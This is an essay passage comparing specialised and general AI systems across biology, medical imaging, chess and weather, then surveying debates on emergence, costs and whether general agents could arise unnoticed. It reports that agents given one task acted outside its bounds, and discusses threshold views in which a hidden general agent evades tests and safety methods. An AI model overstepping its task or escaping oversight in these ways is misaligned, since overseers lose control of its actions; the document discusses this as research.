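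For the protein designer, the comparison supports using a large general model that has also trained on a lot of protein data. A developer who could not afford one would do better with a small specialised model than with a general model whose only training data on proteins came from textbooks.

### Medical images

Studies of medical images control for more of these differences, and their results are mixed. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 12 sets of images from fields such as radiology and dermatology. Most of the medical models had a general counterpart from the same family. The researchers scored diagnosis by how often a model ranked a diseased image above a healthy one, so guessing would score 50%.

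Without further training, the medical models outperformed the general models by an average of 4 percentage points in diagnosis, a difference that chance could explain. Their 7-point lead in answering questions about images was statistically clearer. Zhong and colleagues then gave the general models a small amount of extra training on each target dataset. The adapted general models beat the unadapted medical models by 18 points in diagnosis and 9 in answering questions about images.

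On one set of chest X-rays, this training raised the general models' average from 50.4%, about what guessing would give, to 84.5%. The training fitted a simple classifier to the numbers that the network already produced for each image, and left the network itself unchanged. A network trained on pictures and captions from the web therefore already produced different numbers for healthy and diseased lungs, even though it could not label the images reliably without the classifier.

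The comparison gives the general models an advantage, because only they had been trained on the target images. When the researchers adapted both kinds, the general models led by 5 or 6 points, but on types of image that were rare or absent in the medical models' training. Only the lead in answering questions was statistically significant. The researchers did not compare the two kinds after adapting both to the types of image most common in the medical models' training. The results can help a hospital choose between a ready-made medical model and a general one it is willing to adapt, but they do not show that medical training has no value.

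In a study of retinal images, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, trained every model on each task in the same way. They compared RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images, with smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They also trained four networks from scratch on the task alone. The percentages of correct answers were:

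| Task | Best model pretrained on photographs | Best RETFound model | Average from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting retinal scans into eight categories | 97.96 | 97.29 | 91.76 |
| Grading diabetic macular oedema | 99.24 | 99.06 | 87.43 |
| Detecting glaucoma | 93.19 | 92.57 | 81.54 |
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | 69.61 | 71.15 | 48.72 |

RETFound led only on diabetic retinopathy, where a model must separate five subtly different stages of severity. Some of the gaps between the first two columns may be luck, because they are small and Isztl and colleagues used one fixed random seed and reported each model's best accuracy during training. RETFound falls very slightly behind on retinopathy too when the measure gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

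Unlike in the biology comparison, the specialist here was the larger model. RETFound has 303 million parameters and the best general networks have fewer than 30 million, but the extra size gave RETFound almost no advantage. The networks trained only on the task's own images did clearly worst, and they tended to fall further behind on harder tasks. The other networks had learned from pictures of dogs and lorries to detect edges, textures and shapes, which are just as useful for analysing images of eyes.

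### Chess, protein structure and weather

Chess programs still play far better than general language models. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that writing a program much stronger than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest human player, is no longer particularly difficult. In the final of a tournament for general language models in August 2025, xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly lost its queen against o3. Newer models may play better, but their own skill matters little if they can run software, because a language model can call a chess program and the two together play as well as the program does.

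The evidence on protein structure is less direct. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example of what a system can achieve when its designers fit the data and architecture to one scientific problem. The results they cite date from 2021, when AlphaFold was being compared with other methods for predicting protein structure. They show how much a specialised system can achieve, but not that it outperforms a general one. As with chess, a general model can run AlphaFold as a tool, so there is little reason for the two to compete.

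Weather forecasting is similar. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of weather records, beat the leading conventional forecasting system, a physics-based simulation, on about 90% of the measures tested. This too was a comparison between specialised systems. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data. Its developers then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of cyclones. Varied data from within its field helped Aurora, as it helped the network that wrote programs for Karel the robot, but neither weather system can work outside its field.

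### What predicts the winner

Three properties of a task might predict whether a specialised or a general system does it better. If scoring an attempt takes little computation, a specialised system can be trained on millions of attempts. If the input is of a kind that is rare in general models' training data, such as a grid of air pressures, their broad training may not help. And if the task requires wide background knowledge, a specialised system may lack it.

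| Field | Cheap, exact scoring | Unusual input | Wide background knowledge | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | No | No | Specialists |
| Weather | Yes, from past records | Yes | No | Specialists, with no general rival |
| Biological sequences | No | Yes | No | Large general model with the specialist's data |
| Retinal images | No | Partly | No | Nearly level |
| Olympiad mathematics | Yes, in Lean | No | Some | Level in 2025 |
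| Programming contests | Yes | No | Some | General models |
| Laboratory questions | No | Partly | Yes | General models |

Chess and programming contests are both easy to score, but specialised systems do better at chess and general systems do better at programming contests. Ease of scoring therefore does not predict which kind of system will do better. A reliable score lets any system improve through practice, and the developers of general models now use such scores too.

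Unusual input is a better sign that a task needs specialisation. Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component for signals that change over time, such as recordings of heartbeats or animal calls. On nine such tasks it beat every general model that its developers tested, and on one it scored 88.3 while none of the others scored above 17.9. Most of those models were small or older, so the size of the gap may be misleading. Intern-S1-Pro is also a general system itself, since it answers questions about mathematics and earth science. Unusual input seems to need specialised training or a specialised component, but a general system can have either.

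Chess does not fit this pattern, because language models were trained on the records of many games. Chess programs win mainly by speed. They can examine millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a few sentences about one. A small specialised program has a lasting advantage wherever the work consists of a huge number of quick, similar judgments.

The case for background knowledge rests largely on the laboratory questions, which are confounded. Han and colleagues also gave eleven of the models tools, and ten of these could both search the web and run code. All eleven improved. One of the Qwen models rose from 36.6% to 45.5%, but Gemini 4 Argon rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. Of the corrections that the researchers attributed to tools, nearly half came from looking up facts and more than a third from using code to examine an image. The tools also led the models to replace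 250 right answers with wrong ones. A specialist could therefore get some of its background knowledge from outside, if it could identify what to look up and evaluate what it found.

With only seven fields, anyone who sorts them after seeing the results can find a pattern. None of these comparisons used a specialist and a general model trained at the same time, with the same budget and the same data from the field, which would be a better test.

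### The argument for specialising

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue that specialists should win under those conditions. Their paper reports no experiments, and it relies partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which does not settle the matter for real tasks. They also make the simpler argument that capacity and computing power used for folding laundry are not available for folding proteins. Tasks can also interfere with each other directly, which researchers call negative transfer.

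Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$. Protein folding works best with $w = 1$ and laundry with $w = 3$, and the loss on each task is the squared distance from its best value. Training on both equally minimises

$$(w-1)^2 + (w-3)^2,$$

which gives $w = 2$ and a loss of 1 on each task. Two separate models would each have had a loss of zero. If both tasks had worked best with $w = 1$, however, sharing would have cost nothing, and each task's examples would have helped the model to find the right value for the other.

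Intern-S1-Pro's developers met this problem when they combined scientific data with ordinary text. They say that mixing the two directly can cause negative transfer and confuse the model's reasoning. Part of their solution was to put a different instruction before each kind of data during training, so the model could learn to treat them differently. In the toy example, the model could then use $w = 1$ when told to fold proteins and $w = 3$ when told to do laundry. Intern-S1-Pro also has a router that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, so only about 22 billion of its trillion parameters are active at a time.

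Goldfeder and colleagues count such routing as evidence for their view, on the grounds that a general model built this way works well because of its specialised parts. They predict that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will fall short of a protein specialist unless it specialises internally. They may be right, but that exception makes the prediction hard to test, because one could attribute any general model's win to hidden specialisation. It also weakens the practical case for building a separate system for every task, since a developer can get the same benefits from one system if it can contain the specialised parts.

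The argument that limited resources favour specialisation is weaker when budgets are unequal. Seto and colleagues advised developers who want one specialist and have a fixed budget to train on the target field for as long as the data last. But the developer of a general model can spend far more, because customers in hundreds of fields share the cost. A protein company with a thousandth of that budget may not be able to make up the difference by specialising.

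Goldfeder and colleagues want AI systems to know about more than one thing. They propose judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, and they expect fast learners to start from generic knowledge learned from large amounts of unlabelled data. They also accept that methods that use more computing power tend to beat those built on human expertise. In their view, the designers of a protein system will need to know less and less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on them. Developers already do much of this when they adapt foundation models to particular tasks.

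### Services, foundation models and cost

Before large language models became widely known, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of specialised services, each of which performs some task. One service would develop new ones, so a company that needed a protein designer could ask for one and the service would build it. The collection as a whole could then be generally intelligent, in the sense that it could provide any service, without containing a single agent that did everything.

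Drexler's services are task-focused in the sense used here, but some of them may have broad knowledge and abilities. He argued, for example, that extensive knowledge of the world can improve a translation system whose only job is to translate.

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo contrasted two ways of developing AI: a task-based approach, in which developers train a system for each task separately, and a generalisation-based approach, in which a system acquires broad skills and then applies them to new tasks with little or no further training. He compared the first to electricity, because people had to invent separate ways of applying it to light, heat and motors. His example of the second was humans, who now run airlines using abilities that evolved in small bands of hunter-gatherers. Ngo expected the task-based approach to work where data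 are plentiful, but he doubted that it could produce a good chief executive, because nobody can run a company a million times to see which decisions succeed.

The comparisons support part of Ngo's division between two sources of skill, but one system can draw on both. GraphCast had decades of weather records to learn from, and chess programs can produce as many games as they need. Intern-S1-Pro, however, did best on biological sequences by combining the two approaches, with broad training first and a large amount of specialised data later.

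Foundation models also changed the costs. If developers trained every service from scratch, each would need its own data and its own large bill for computing. A foundation model is expensive to train once and cheap to adapt many times. Let $F$ be the cost of the foundation model, $a$ the cost of adapting it to one task, and $s$ the cost of training a specialist from scratch. For $N$ tasks, the foundation model is cheaper when

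$$F + aN < sN, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N > \frac{F}{s-a}.$$

With invented figures of $100 million for $F$, $100,000 for $a$ and $5 million for $s$, the foundation model is cheaper if it is used for at least 21 tasks. A single foundation model can serve thousands of uses, so most developers of specialised systems have good reason to start from someone else's general model. Automation could then spread faster than if every task needed its own expensive project.

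Running costs, however, favour specialised systems. The Intern-S1-Pro paper cites translation research in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times as large as a model for one pair. The large model has fewer parameters than hundreds of separate models would, but someone who only needs French translated into English has to run a much larger model than a single-pair one. Suppose a general model costs one cent per request, and a smaller, single-task version costs a tenth of a cent. If making the smaller version costs $90,000, it pays for itself after ten million requests. A busy translation service would reach that number quickly, but a company that designs a few hundred proteins a year never would.

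Together, these costs suggest an economy in which a few firms train general models and many others turn them into task-focused products. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that most of the services would be built on a shared foundation model, so a flaw in that model could carry over into all of them. Foundation models also weaken his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because training a model to predict text on many subjects has turned out to produce many abilities at once. But a product does not have to use all of those abilities, and a general model used only for translation still provides a limited service.

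### From tools to agents

Branwen, who argued that machines have substitutes for curiosity, doubts that limited services will stay that way. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he contrasts tools, which only give answers, with agents, which also act on them. A person has to read a tool's advice and decide what to do, so a company that lets its system act directly can respond faster and at lower cost than a rival that does not, as in high-speed trading, where a human trader would be far too slow.

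He adds that agents can also become more intelligent than tools because they can choose how to use their own computing power, including which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to stop. The experiment with laboratory questions gives this some support, since all eleven models did better when they could choose whether to search the web or run code. But the best model improved only modestly, and when tools led to new errors, the most common cause was that a model failed to combine what it had found with the original evidence.

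Branwen's argument is about whether systems act on their own, which they can do with a narrow range of abilities. A trading program acts on its own but works only in its market. AlphaZero has the kind of control over computation that Branwen means, because it chooses which continuations to explore, but it can play only board games. Competition could therefore fill the economy with agents that are each narrow.

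Whether acting makes a system broader depends on what it has to deal with. If the protein designer controlled a laboratory robot, the work would require knowledge of pipettes and reaction times, which a specialised system could learn. If its owners also had it buy chemicals, negotiate with suppliers and report to regulators, the work would require knowledge of contracts, prices and people. Companies save the most when they automate the whole job, so the pressure Branwen describes would tend to add such duties one at a time. A company could use several specialised systems that pass work to one another, or one general model that already has some ability in all these duties. The general model would usually be quicker to set up, because nobody would have to decide in advance which system should handle each unexpected event.

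## How general ability has arisen so far, by accident and by design

A company that buys a general model to automate a whole job has chosen generality. People use "by accident" for three different outcomes, so whether generality could also arise without anyone choosing it depends on which one they mean.

Developers may get an unintended ability, as when a system built to predict text can also translate. They may get unintended generality, which would happen if a team tried to build a protein designer and its system also became competent in law, cooking and software. Or they may build an unnoticed general agent, which can pursue goals across many fields while they still think of it as a tool for one job. Unintended abilities are common, but this does not show that unintended generality is likely, because a laboratory that deliberately trains a general model will also find abilities in it that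 nobody planned. Such a laboratory might also fail to notice that the model had become a general agent.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers use "emergence" both for jumps in test scores as models grow and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. An unplanned ability can develop gradually, and developers may have wanted one that appears suddenly.

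### Minds without a designer

Human intelligence is the clearest case of general ability that nobody intended. Evolution produced it without aiming at anything. Animals that left more surviving offspring passed on more of their genes, and over hundreds of millions of years this led to minds that can do chemistry.

Lesser forms of generality may have evolved more widely. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik, 2017) reviews tests in which animals tried several unrelated problems. If animals that do well on one problem also tend to do well on the others, a single statistical factor can account for part of the difference between individuals. The reviewers found recent studies consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they warned that such a factor needs further checks before anyone treats it as intelligence. A healthier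 or bolder mouse might also do better on every problem. They found most support for the theory that general intelligence depends on young animals learning survival skills from others.

Minds as general as ours are still very rare, perhaps because specialists usually get more power from the same effort. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, illustrates this with three invented abilities, social, spatial and scientific, whose product measures an animal's or a machine's power. Suppose that minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their products are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided mind is the most powerful. Wei Dai objected in the comments that humans took up chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any species specialised for them, which suggests that building a general mind and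 letting it specialise works well. The objection has some force, but no other species could have specialised in chemical engineering before people built chemical plants.

Our own existence is weak evidence about how easily general minds arise, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Whether intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it did evolve, so finding ourselves on one does not straightforwardly favour the higher figure. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this problem, such as the problem-solving abilities of crows and octopuses, whose lineages separated from ours long before our ancestors became clever. They concluded that these cases, together with the timing of steps in evolution, can weaken the problem, and that some theories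 of how to reason from one's own existence remove it completely.

Evolution therefore shows that a process can produce general minds without aiming at them, but not that this is likely. Our ancestors also faced a very broad range of problems, including finding food, avoiding predators, raising young and dealing with one another in changing climates. A protein-design system trained only on amino-acid sequences has nothing comparably broad to learn from.

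### What OpenAI intended

The first widely known general language models were meant to be general. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on GPT-2, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described existing systems as "narrow experts" and said they wanted more general ones that could perform many tasks, eventually without a specially labelled dataset for each. They reasoned that ordinary text already contains demonstrations of many tasks. For example, an article may quote a French sentence and then translate it into English, so a model that learns to predict such articles has to learn some translation.

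The team therefore chose varied web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text in all. GPT-2 achieved the best results yet on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text, without training on any of them. Its developers had intended it to be general, but they were surprised that it could translate some French into English, although badly, because they had removed pages that were not in English. When they checked, they found that about 10 megabytes of French had remained in the training text.

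GPT-3 extended the same plan. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The team suspected that larger models would be better at picking up a task from a few examples in their input, and could check this by comparing the eight. The largest model did this well enough to beat specially trained systems on some tasks, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* notes, while GPT-2 had mostly lacked the ability. Participants in a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that scaling up the model and its data was enough to achieve such results.

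GPT-3 could also write simple Python programs, which nobody had trained it to do. OpenAI turned this unintended ability into a product by fine-tuning GPT models on a large collection of code. The resulting system, Codex, solved most of a set of short programming problems when given 100 attempts at each. But *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that starting from a model already trained on general text only made training faster and did not improve the final results, as the team had expected it to. The researchers suggest this was because they had so much code to train on.

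This result fits Seto and colleagues' advice about training a single specialist. General training revealed that language models could program, but a team with enough code did not need general training for these short problems. Even a model trained only on code would have learned some English, because comments and documentation contain a good deal of ordinary language.

All three models had unintended abilities, but their generality was intended, since OpenAI chose broad data to get broad competence. A developer could also choose broad data for a narrower reason. If a company trained a translation service on most of the web to give it the broad knowledge that Drexler thought useful, it might end up with a general model even though it only wanted better translations.

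### Sudden abilities

Even developers who want a general model may not know what it will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They measured size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA needed about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

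In one example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, at least when it was shown only one solved example. Its developers thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause. But PaLM, a later Google model with the same basic design, did better than guessing once it had 540 billion parameters, so scaling up produced the ability without a new design.

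Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps appear "due to the researcher's choice of metric", as *Emergence* (2025) quotes them. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers will record a success with probability

$$p^5.$$

If $p$ rises from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% as models grow, the score goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The models seem to learn arithmetic suddenly on this test, even though they have improved at a steady rate. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced such scores with continuous ones, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

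Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that small models often became better at predicting the right answer before their test scores rose. However, they also saw jumps in multiple-choice tests, where a model picks one option instead of having to get many digits right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a later reply in which Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value, and this threshold remained when they used continuous scores.

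Some of the jumps in ability are due to chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers. Models of the same size with different random starting values tended either to do well or to fail. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth curve, depending on the starting values.

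Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the internal workings of language models at the point when an ability appeared. They used saved copies from ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. One task was to continue a string that had begun to repeat itself. All ten runs learned this at both 160 and 410 million parameters, while some runs of smaller models never did. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

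The researchers then copied the transformer's attention weights from just after the jump into the copy from just before it. This alone restored most of the ability, so the earlier copy was apparently missing little except attention to the right information. In a separate experiment, small transformers had to compute parities, each from three relevant bits among 16. They learned in sudden steps, but with a built-in bias toward the right bits, they learned smoothly and almost at once. The main difficulty was therefore finding the relevant information, as it was in the parity experiments by Michaud and colleagues.

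The dispute continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the jumps mainly as a possible product of the scoring. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a month later, concludes that scoring explains some cases but not all, citing sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures shifted at the same point in training, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed for some real discontinuities.

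Some sudden abilities may be predictable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 identically designed small transformers and tracked when each formed a component that attends to the previous token. Models need this component before they can continue repeated sequences, and the 30 models formed it in almost exactly the same order as they gained that ability. The component appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training run. Howe stresses that this method works only in small models and for abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know. For larger systems, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls reliable prediction of task performance an unsolved challenge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records disagreement about how unpredictable sudden gains in ability are.

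This shows that the developers of the large models in the dispute could not list the models' abilities in advance. It is not evidence of unintended generality, because the developers had trained all of them on broad text.

### Building without understanding

Several writers argue that general intelligence cannot come from work on particular tasks. Chollet bases this argument on his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills. By this definition, a program that needs ten games to become good at an unfamiliar board game is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, even if they end up playing equally well. A developer who trains a system on ever more data may therefore raise its score without improving its ability to learn, and be no closer to general intelligence.

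Chollet's argument holds for a system like Mini-Enedina, which could only analyse shafts. It is weaker for systems trained on varied data. Such training enabled GPT-3, and even the small transformers in the task-diversity experiments, to learn new tasks from a few examples. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, ARC, to test learning from very few examples. Claude Opus 5, a general model, scored 97.5% on the original version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). By then, developers had had seven years to train models on similar puzzles, so Chollet's argument is also a reason for caution about the score.

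Peter Voss, who runs the AI company Aigo.ai, makes a similar argument about engineering teams in *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), published in Towards Data Science. He argues that narrow systems use incompatible designs and usually lack memory, reasoning or the ability to learn as they go, which engineers can't simply add later. He also argues that most teams are unlikely to find the right design by accident, because few have a theory of general intelligence.

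Narrow work can produce a component that turns out to be general, although Voss is probably right that nobody could have combined Deep Blue, Watson and a driving program into a general mind. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation, and the transformer later became the basis of models that write software and prove theorems. Developers have also added search, stored notes and other tools to language models with some success. However, the parameters of these models normally stay fixed while people use them, so Voss could say that real-time learning is still missing.

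The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 Aeon essay. He thinks people are general because they can create new explanations, and that nobody knows how they do it. He compares expecting a general intelligence without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough. He accepts that the missing insight could be a single idea, since the genetic difference between humans and other apes is small, but somebody would have to think of it first.

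Evolution produced the human mind, which shows that a general mind can arise without a builder who understands it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this example in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, where he argued that computing power can partly replace insight. As computers get cheaper, he reasoned, people need less understanding of thought to build a machine that thinks. Gradient descent partly supports his argument, because developers write the training procedure without knowing how the finished network will work.

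Richard Friedberg described the same choice in a 1958 remark that Chollet quotes. He wrote that to make a machine practise a profession, people must either reduce the profession to an exact science or build a machine that can work without precise instructions. Deep Blue's designers took the first approach and OpenAI took the second. OpenAI's developers understood little about how GPT-3 produced its answers, but they were trying to make it general. Yudkowsky's argument therefore makes it plausible that people will build a general system they do not understand, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they will build one without trying to.

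### Whether one reward is enough

Unintended generality would be more likely if pursuing a single goal forced a system to become general. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose in *Reward is enough* (2021) that it can. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with rivals. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might need vision, dexterity and the language to persuade children to make less mess. If they are right, designers need not aim at each ability separately, because a good enough learner will acquire whatever abilities it needs to earn its reward.

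The argument depends heavily on the squirrel and the robot living in a complicated world. AlphaZero also had a single reward, but the board contained nothing for it to learn except the game. An agent in a varied world may still not become general because, like the agent in the nine-room maze, it may never find the reward. Silver and colleagues do not claim to know how much experience a learner would need. A hypothesis about a sufficiently powerful learner is also hard to test, since anyone can explain a failure by saying the learner wasn't powerful enough.

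Peter Vamplew and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number cannot represent conflicting goals well, such as finding food and staying safe. They argue that animals have several separate kinds of reward, and that AI systems built to maximise one number could be dangerous. For example, a protein-design system rewarded only for binding strength could produce toxic molecules without losing any reward. But this objection concerns how many goals a general system should have, and several rewards in a rich environment could produce unplanned abilities just as well as one.

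In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents given a single task had acted outside the bounds of that task. Giving a system one objective therefore does not guarantee that its attention will be narrow.

### A spectrum or a threshold

How generality develops partly determines whether anyone would notice a general agent before it became powerful. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this in writing in 2021. Ngo proposed a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more and more real-world patterns, a system has to start using some patterns to predict others, and so gradually builds a world model. He admitted that he had held a different view before the GPT models succeeded. Yudkowsky replied that one could accept such a spectrum and still doubt that models like GPT would ever get far enough along it.

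The main evidence for a sudden change is that humans build spacecraft and chimpanzees do not. Ngo thinks this gap exaggerates the difference in underlying intelligence. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the lineages separated too recently for evolution to have fundamentally changed how the brain works. Smaller adaptations could have let humans learn from one another and accumulate knowledge, which then made intelligence far more useful. AI systems already learn from human culture during training, so Ngo does not expect them to make the same leap later.

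A steady improvement could still have abrupt effects. Shulman commented on Ngo's argument that reducing the rate of errors at each step might greatly improve performance on work that requires long chains of reasoning. If each step has a 99% chance of success, a plan of 100 independent steps succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain away sudden abilities, but here the jump matters, because a user who needs the whole plan to work gets little from a system that gets 99 of 100 steps right.

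In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), the independent AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that general intelligence has a sharp threshold. He compares it to universal computation. A machine that meets a few simple conditions can run any program, given enough time and memory, while one that falls just short cannot. He thinks the ability to learn to model any kind of system is likewise all or nothing. On this view, an AI capable of useful invention cannot be a narrow specialist. A program that could found a new branch of mathematics would already have the machinery for strategy and deception.

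Ruthenis does not expect the change to be obvious from outside. At first, learned habits might control nearly all of a system's behavior, and the general part very little. Tests would then mostly measure those habits, and developers could have a general agent without noticing. Safety methods that worked on it might fail once the general part took over. He also worries that developers who found out how to produce general intelligence would apply the method to an already enormous model, where the general part might stay weak for only a few training steps.

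A commenter on the essay pointed out that even very simple systems are capable of universal computation. If generality has a similarly low threshold, AI systems may have reached it decades ago, and people could learn from today's systems how to handle later ones. The commenter also noted that logic, planning and art, like chess, had turned out not to need a general mind. Ruthenis answered that people seem able to understand every strategy other animals use, which he would not expect if human intelligence were just another collection of special skills. But people may fail to notice strategies they can't understand.

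AlphaZero, AlphaTensor and FunSearch count against the strongest version of Ruthenis's claim, since they made useful discoveries without competence in other fields. He could reply that none of them founded a new field. In 2023 he argued that language models' ideas seemed stale and had led to no scientific breakthroughs. Language models have since proved open conjectures, but experts have not settled how new the ideas in the proofs are. Ruthenis had also already warned that success on a new problem might only mean it was close to familiar ones, which makes his position hard to test from a system's achievements.

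The two views imply different warning signs. If Ngo is right, weaker systems will show partial versions of the abilities that could make later ones dangerous, and developers can watch those abilities grow. Ngo expected this evidence to accumulate and make the problem easier to understand. If Ruthenis is right, good test results may reveal little, and developers would need tools that detect general reasoning inside a network while that reasoning is still weak. Howe's forecasts show that internal signs can sometimes precede an ability, but Howe knew which component to look for, and nobody has identified one for general intelligence. The sudden changes that Baherwani and colleagues found are compatible with both views, because many small jumps at different times can add up to gradual progress.

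### Generality and the choice of training

Regulators already have to judge how general models are, and they do so partly from choices developers make before training. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

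Developers can estimate training compute in advance. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, three times the threshold. The version with 13 billion parameters comes to $2.3 \times 10^{22}$, well below it, although three-digit addition had already appeared at that size. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and accepts exceptions in both directions. A smaller model counts as general-purpose if it can in fact perform a wide range of tasks, and a larger one does not if it can't.

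Most of the Commission's examples of exceptions are large narrow models. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using $10^{24}$ FLOP, passes the numerical test because it generates text, but the Commission excludes it if transcription is all it does well. The same applies to models that only generate speech from text or music from lyrics. Chess programs and weather models trained with the same amount of compute fail the test because they do not generate language, images or video. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP on a broad range of internet text, however, probably counts as general, and the Commission treats the breadth of that text as further evidence of generality.

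The guidelines are not binding, and they set out a legal test, not a scientific result. Still, their examples match the record of the GPT models. People can make a good guess about whether a system will be general if they know how varied its training data are, what it can produce and how large its training run is. They cannot predict its particular abilities in the same way. The numerical test also would not distinguish a language model that only answers questions from an agent that pursues goals.

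A protein-design model trained only on amino-acid sequences would fall outside the Commission's test, however much compute its developers used. Suppose the developers then added scientific papers, conversations and web pages to its training data so that users could describe proteins in ordinary words. Later they might add contracts and computer code so that it could order chemicals and run laboratory equipment. Each addition would help with protein design, and the developers might never decide to build a general system. But they would know what they had added, and could test the model for abilities outside protein design each time.
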